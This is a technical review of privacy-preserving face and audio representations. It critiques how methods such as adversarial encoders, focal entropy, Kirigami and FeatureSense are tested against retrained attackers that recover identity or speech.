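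Others had already criticised this kind of testing. In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) wrote that researchers make impressive claims for their face anonymisation methods but sometimes don't test them convincingly. *Validating Privacy Preserving Face Recognition under a Minimum Assumption* (2024) found that designers of privacy-preserving face recognition systems often test them under unrealistic assumptions.

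### Does a speaker's identity stay hidden?

Speaker identity was hard to remove in the speech experiments. Chae and Son trained a small encoder, the closest counterpart to PAN, to hide the speaker, but their attacker still identified the right person about 13 times as often as random guessing would.

Wu and colleagues' experiment with altered pitch shows why the attacker must be retrained. Their sex classifier did little better than chance on altered speech at first, but was almost always right after some training on it. They altered the pitch with a fixed rule rather than a trained encoder, but with either method, testing only against an attacker that hasn't been retrained can make the speech seem more private than it is.

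PAN doesn't settle the question. One of its six tasks was to recognise nine kinds of everyday sound, and Liu and colleagues list background voices among the things a user might want to hide. But they trained the encoder for that task only to resist reconstruction, without speaker labels, and measured only the squared error of the rebuilt sound, which doesn't reliably show whether a voice is recognisable.

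### How defenders have responded

#### Testing with new attackers

The simplest remedy is to freeze the finished encoder and train new attackers on its output. Liu and colleagues did this in 2019. They tried several designs of classifier and decoder, including a decoder that mirrored the encoder layer by layer, and reported results for the strongest. The new attackers did about as well as those used in training. This rules out the crudest failure, in which the encoder defeats only one particular network, but all these attackers were ordinary classifiers and decoders, and the attack by Yang and colleagues succeeded by adding a different step.

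Klein and Nabi tested a stronger attacker in 2025. Their encoder describes celebrities' faces by 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling, while hiding which of 10,177 people each photograph shows. A new classifier identified the right person 0.7% of the time, and one with about twice the capacity did so 0.9% of the time. The small rise is encouraging, but a determined attacker might do much more than double the network's size. Klein and Nabi say this method cannot guarantee privacy against every unseen attacker.

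Training against a simulated attacker also strengthened Leggio and colleagues' 2026 defence of split inference, but at a clear cost in accuracy.

#### Making the attacker unsure

Another change addresses the attacker who is confidently wrong. Instead of maximising the attacker's error, the designer maximises its uncertainty. If the attacker gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N possible people, the encoder is trained to raise the entropy

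−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is highest when every person gets the same probability. With two classes, the encoder now aims for an attacker that answers 50–50, and reversing its answers gains nothing.

When there are many classes, an encoder can raise ordinary entropy a lot by making a person hard to tell from thousands of strangers who look nothing like them, while leaving the few real lookalikes easy to separate. Klein and Nabi therefore use what they call focal entropy. They split the possible people into the most similar ones (16 for celebrities) and everyone else, and train the encoder to make the attacker's probabilities even within each group.

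| Training on celebrity faces | Attributes correct | Person named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 91% | 75.1% |
| Ordinary entropy | 90% | 6.1% |
| Focal entropy | 90% | Below 1% |

This is a large reduction for one percentage point of accuracy. In a test with 20 broad groups of photographs, focal entropy raised task accuracy from 70% to 82% without making the attacker more successful.

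Still, the stronger attacker's 0.9% accuracy is about 90 times chance, since guessing evenly among 10,177 people would be right only 0.01% of the time. Some of this leak may be unavoidable, because the attributes themselves reveal something about identity. Identifying one person takes about 13.3 bits, and 40 yes-or-no answers can carry up to 40 bits. Many of the answers overlap, and others, such as whether the person is smiling, change from one photograph to the next. But a stable combination of sex, face shape and hair could rule out many people. Klein and Nabi found that attributes closely tied to identity, such as sex, lost the most accuracy.

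The test also covers only people for whom the attacker already has labelled examples. Klein and Nabi leave tests on people outside the training data to future work, so it is unknown whether an attacker could tell that two vectors came from the same unseen person.

#### Splitting the features

In a design known as disentanglement, the same encoder produces two vectors for each face, one for the task and another, the residual, for identity. A pair of classifiers rewards the encoder for putting each kind of information in its own vector, and a pair of attackers penalises it for putting either kind in the wrong vector. After training, the designer discards the residual and sends only the task vector.

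The split lets the encoder store identity in the residual instead of the task vector, and it lets researchers see what each vector contains. Faces that Klein and Nabi rebuilt from the task vector had smiles, teeth and a general outline, with shadows around the eyes if the person wore glasses. Faces rebuilt from the residual had the person's skin colour and style of eyes. This is how a successful split should look, though the researchers chose the examples and judged them by eye.

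Speech divides naturally into words and voice. One encoder produces content features many times a second, another produces a single voice vector for the whole recording, and a decoder learns to rebuild the speech from both. A dictation service would receive only the content features. But learning to rebuild speech doesn't keep the voice out of the content features, because a second copy of the voice doesn't make the reconstruction worse. The designer has to keep it out, for example by making the content features too small to hold both words and voice, or by removing whatever stays constant throughout the recording.

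With MFCCs, for example, the phone can subtract the recording's average vector c̄ from each frame's vector cₜ and send

cₜ − c̄

This removes much of the speaker's typical timbre but keeps the changes from frame to frame that distinguish the words. Those changes also carry the speaker's rhythm, accent and range of formant movement, which differ from person to person. Because the words and the voice are mixed in the signal, a split like this removes only some of the information that identifies the speaker.

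*Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-preserving Speech Representation Learning* adds noise to its speech features as an extra safeguard.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues' 2026 system makes the cleanest split, since the only content it keeps is a transcript. A transcript has no pitch, rhythm or timbre for an attacker to recover. It is also no use to a service that detects coughs or angry tones, because that service needs some of the sound the transcript leaves out.

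## Simple audio features for narrow tasks

A service that detects coughs, smoke alarms or running taps does not need a transcript, and it may not need a trained encoder either. The device can compute a few simple measurements of the sound and send only those. An engineer chooses the measurements by hand, so it is clear what each one describes.

### What one measurement can describe

Chhaglani, Gummeson and Shenoy (2024), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Audio Classification Systems*, used about ten such measurements. Three of the simplest are:

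- **Zero-crossing rate**, which counts how often the wave changes sign. A pure tone at 500 Hz does so 1,000 times a second, while a hiss does so many thousands of times.
- **Loudness**, usually the root mean square √((1/N) Σxₙ²) of the N samples in a window.
- **Spectral flatness**, the geometric mean of the power at each frequency divided by the ordinary mean. It is 1 for a perfectly even spectrum and close to 0 for a single tone.

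Loudness distinguishes a slammed door from a quiet room, and flatness distinguishes running water from a beeping alarm. But neither measures where in the spectrum the energy lies. Suppose the power in four bands, from low to high, is 8, 4, 2 and 1. The geometric mean is 2.83 and the ordinary mean is 3.75, so the flatness is 0.75. Reordering the powers to 1, 2, 8 and 4 moves the peak from the first band to the third but leaves the flatness and loudness unchanged. The vocal tract turns one vowel into another by moving peaks in this way.

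The zero-crossing rate would change because it roughly follows the strongest frequency, but one number can't give the positions of two or three formants. MFCCs describe the envelope with 13 numbers per frame.

### Three ways to hide speech

Earlier designers mostly tried to remove or garble the speech and keep the rest of the sound.

*PrivacyMic* (Iravantchi, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) removes audible frequencies with an electronic filter between the microphone and the converter that turns its signal into numbers. The filter blocks everything below 8,000 Hz or, on a stricter setting, 16,000 Hz, which is about as high as most adults can hear. An attacker who takes over the software can't recover frequencies that the converter never received. Household objects make a lot of ultrasound. On recordings of 127 objects, a classifier using audible sound without the speech frequencies was right 50.5%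 of the time, and adding ultrasound raised this to 90.3%. Eight listeners couldn't transcribe any words of the filtered speech, and three speech recognition programs detected no speech in it. The paper gives no word error rate.

*SAMoSA* (Mollyn, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes a smartwatch system that lowers the audio sampling rate to at most 1,000 samples a second and adds data from the watch's motion sensors. It recognised 26 activities with 92.2% accuracy, but only 69.7% when it also had to work out when an activity was happening and in what kind of room. Fifteen listeners had a word error rate of about 96% on speech sampled 1,000 times a second, compared with 6.8% at 16,000.

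Mollyn and colleagues kept only every 16th sample, reasoning that slow sampling removes the frequencies that carry speech. But they didn't filter out the high frequencies first, so those frequencies folded into the lower range. For example, a 1,200 Hz component appears at 200 Hz. Some speech information may therefore survive in scrambled form.

In 2024, Boovaraghavan, Zhou and colleagues, in *Kirigami*, filtered out detected speech. For each frame's spectrum f, the device computes the probability of speech as

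p = σ(w·f/‖f‖₁ + b)

Dividing by ‖f‖₁, the sum of the spectrum's values, removes the effect of volume. The weights w and the constant b come from training on speech and household sounds, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If p reaches a chosen threshold, the device discards the frame. The filter needs only 129 stored numbers, so it can run on a very cheap chip.

### Words recovered from features once thought safe

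Boovaraghavan and colleagues also tested whether a retrained speech recogniser could transcribe speech that people couldn't understand. They processed about five hours of public speech with their own versions of several earlier systems, including CoughSense and Synthetic Sensors, and used the results to retrain Whisper.

| What Whisper received | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Full spectrum | 3.0% |
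| CoughSense: ten principal components of each 150 milliseconds | 29.3% |
| Synthetic Sensors: ten reduced spectra a second | 32.1% |
| Only frequencies below 300 Hz | 48.2% |
| SAMoSA: 1,000 samples a second | 68.1% |
| Kirigami, loosest setting | 68.7% |
| Kirigami, strictest setting | 89.5% |

Whisper transcribed the CoughSense features of "pizzerias are convenient for quick lunch" as "pitcheeers are convenient for a quick lunch". Without retraining, it did much worse on all the earlier systems.

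Even transcripts with the higher error rates in the table can reveal what a conversation is about. Ten volunteers read Whisper's transcripts and picked the most likely topic from a list. On average, 90% of them chose correctly when the word error rate was below 80%. By that standard, all the earlier systems in the table were unsafe, as was Kirigami on its loosest setting.

The row for frequencies below 300 Hz was supposed to represent PrivacyMic, but the real device keeps only frequencies above 8,000 Hz. The 48.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how well PrivacyMic works. Iravantchi and colleagues didn't rule out reconstruction or test a retrained recogniser.

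Kirigami depends on detecting speech correctly. In three real rooms with seven speakers, it removed only 71% of the speech when run on a laptop and 74% on a small chip, even with an extra step to suppress background noise.

Two systems from September 2026 also keep fuller audio. *AnomaSense* (2026) records for at most one second at a time and masks any speech, but has had only a small preliminary test with a speech recogniser. In *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities*, Nicolaou and Efstratiou (2026) trained a neural network to suppress speech at each moment and frequency, so that a kettle remains audible while someone talks over it. Whisper recovered 5.2% of the words, compared with 89.0% before processing and 2.2% by chance. A program that checks speakers' identities had an error rate of 40% to 45%, where guessing would give 50%. But Nicolaou and Efstratiou didn't retrain either program on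 the processed sound, which they acknowledge can recover more speech.

### How FeatureSense chooses what to send

Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureSense*, extended the earlier set of simple measurements into a library of about 35 features, which the device computes over half-second windows. They first excluded features known to describe speech or voices, including MFCCs, formants and pitch. They then measured how strongly each remaining feature was related to the speaker's sex, and dropped those describing timbre or chroma (how energy is spread over musical notes). The library still includes loudness, zero-crossing rate, flatness, the energy in three frequency bands, and measures of how rough or tonal a sound is.

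An app may need only some of these. For each feature i, the library stores a usefulness score uᵢ, a leakage score pᵢ and a computing time tᵢ. The selection algorithm sets xᵢ to 1 for features it keeps and 0 for the rest, and maximises

Σᵢ (αuᵢ − (1 − α)pᵢ)xᵢ, subject to Σᵢ tᵢxᵢ ≤ T

The developer chooses the time limit T and α, which sets the balance between usefulness and privacy. The usefulness scores come from a classifier of everyday sounds, and the leakage scores from classifiers of age, sex and accent.

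In the published tests, computing all 35 features took only 9 milliseconds and the time limit was 150, so the limit never excluded any, and the algorithm kept every feature for which αuᵢ was greater than (1 − α)pᵢ. It evaluated each feature separately, so it couldn't detect a pair that reveals more together than either feature does alone. For cough detection, it kept all 35 features at α = 1 and six at α = 0.3.

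### What the accuracy figures cover

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy with FeatureSense | Accuracy with full audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | 50 everyday sounds | 81.2% | not comparable |
| AudioSet | Cough or no cough | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| UrbanSound8K | Dog bark, gunshot or air conditioner | 97.1% | 97.6% |

Only the first row covers a whole dataset. The other two results cover only some of the sounds in AudioSet, which has more than 600 kinds, and UrbanSound8K, which has ten, so they show that simple features work for a few distinct sounds. That is still useful, because many real products only need to recognize a few sounds.

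The ESC-50 result may be too high. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with 200-millisecond windows to 81.2% with half-second windows and 77.4% with one-second windows, although one would normally expect longer windows to be easier to recognise. This could happen if windows from the same recording ended up in both the training and test sets, since shorter windows would give the classifier more near-copies to match. The 2024 version, which scored 92.2% after shuffling the data, may have the same problem. Nicolaou and Efstratiou used ESC-50's official division, which keeps nearly all clips from the same recording together.

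### What the 60.6% measures

To score leakage, Chhaglani and colleagues train classifiers to predict the speaker's age, sex and ethnicity. Their speaker information leakage index is

SILI = Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ/A_max

where Aᵢ is the accuracy for attribute i after protection, A_max is the accuracy from raw audio, and the weights wᵢ are normally equal. An index of 1 means that protection made no difference. But complete protection doesn't give 0, because a classifier can still guess. In the cough test, raw audio gave 66.1% accuracy for ethnicity among three groups. Guessing gives 33.3%, so the index for that attribute would be about 0.5 even if the features revealed nothing.

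FeatureSense's 60.6% is the average reduction in speaker leakage compared with four earlier privacy systems: PrivacyMic, SAMoSA, Kirigami and Synthetic Sensors. It isn't a reduction from raw audio, and it doesn't cover words or recognizing individuals. The comparison used the 300 Hz stand-in for PrivacyMic and the loosest setting of Kirigami.

The 60.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. With FeatureSense, the classifiers were right 30% of the time for sex, 40% for age and 31% for ethnicity, an average of about 34%. If 60.6% is the relative fall in accuracy, accuracy with the earlier systems must have averaged about 85%. Yet in the two narrower tests, accuracy on raw audio was only 66.1% for ethnicity and 63.8% for age. Those tests used different samples, so the figures could all be correct, but 60.6% is not a good guide to how much privacy a user gains.

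The low accuracies don't prove that the features hide these attributes either. A score of 30% for sex, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, may reflect a weak classifier. Chae and Son's coarse features, averaged over a whole second, still usually revealed the speaker's sex, although they described the spectrum in much more detail than these do. In the UrbanSound8K test, all 35 FeatureSense features together predicted age about 44% of the time. "Ethnicity" is a misleading label, since the three groups were American, Irish and Australian speakers, so the classifier was predicting accent.

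### Combining the simple features

Chhaglani and colleagues measured how much each feature, taken alone, revealed about the first three formants. They found only weak links and concluded that the features don't leak speech. They didn't try to reconstruct speech from the features with a trained speech generator, and they leave that test to future work.

Testing one feature at a time can miss what several reveal together. The library includes the energy below 500 Hz, from 500 to 2,000 Hz, and above 2,000 Hz, as well as the ratio of the energy below 1,000 Hz to the energy above 1,000 Hz. Suppose the three energies are 50, 30 and 20, and the ratio is 1.5. The total is 100, so 60 must be below 1,000 Hz. 50 of that is below 500 Hz, so 10 is between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and the other 20 of the middle band is between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz. The attacker now has a rough envelope with four bands. Other features,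 such as the average frequency and the spread around it, narrow the shape further.

The long windows probably protect the words better than the choice of features does. Half a second of speech usually contains several speech sounds, and each measurement blends them. The CoughSense result is still a reason for caution. If its 150-millisecond blocks didn't overlap, CoughSense sent about 67 numbers a second, close to the 70 that FeatureSense sends with separate windows, and Whisper still recovered most of the words. But CoughSense used principal component analysis, which keeps as much of the variation as possible, and sent its numbers more than three times as often as FeatureSense. FeatureSense should therefore leak fewer words, though how many fewer is unknown. A developer can choose shorter or heavily overlapping windows, which would give an attacker more information about timing.

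A proper test would follow Boovaraghavan and colleagues by computing all 35 features from transcribed speech, training a recogniser on the sequence of vectors, and counting the words it recovers from new speakers. The same vectors could be used to train a stronger classifier for age, sex and identity.

### Tasks that need the missing information

Simple features can't work for dictation or speaker verification, because those tasks need the information the features are meant to discard. Adding bands and shortening the windows until a recogniser worked would produce something much like MFCCs. Chhaglani and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not work for speech recognition, speaker recognition or emotion detection.

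Even when simple features are enough to classify a sound, the classification itself can be private. A record of when someone coughs, flushes the toilet or runs a tap reveals a good deal about their health and daily routine, and a service that detects these sounds has to receive that information.
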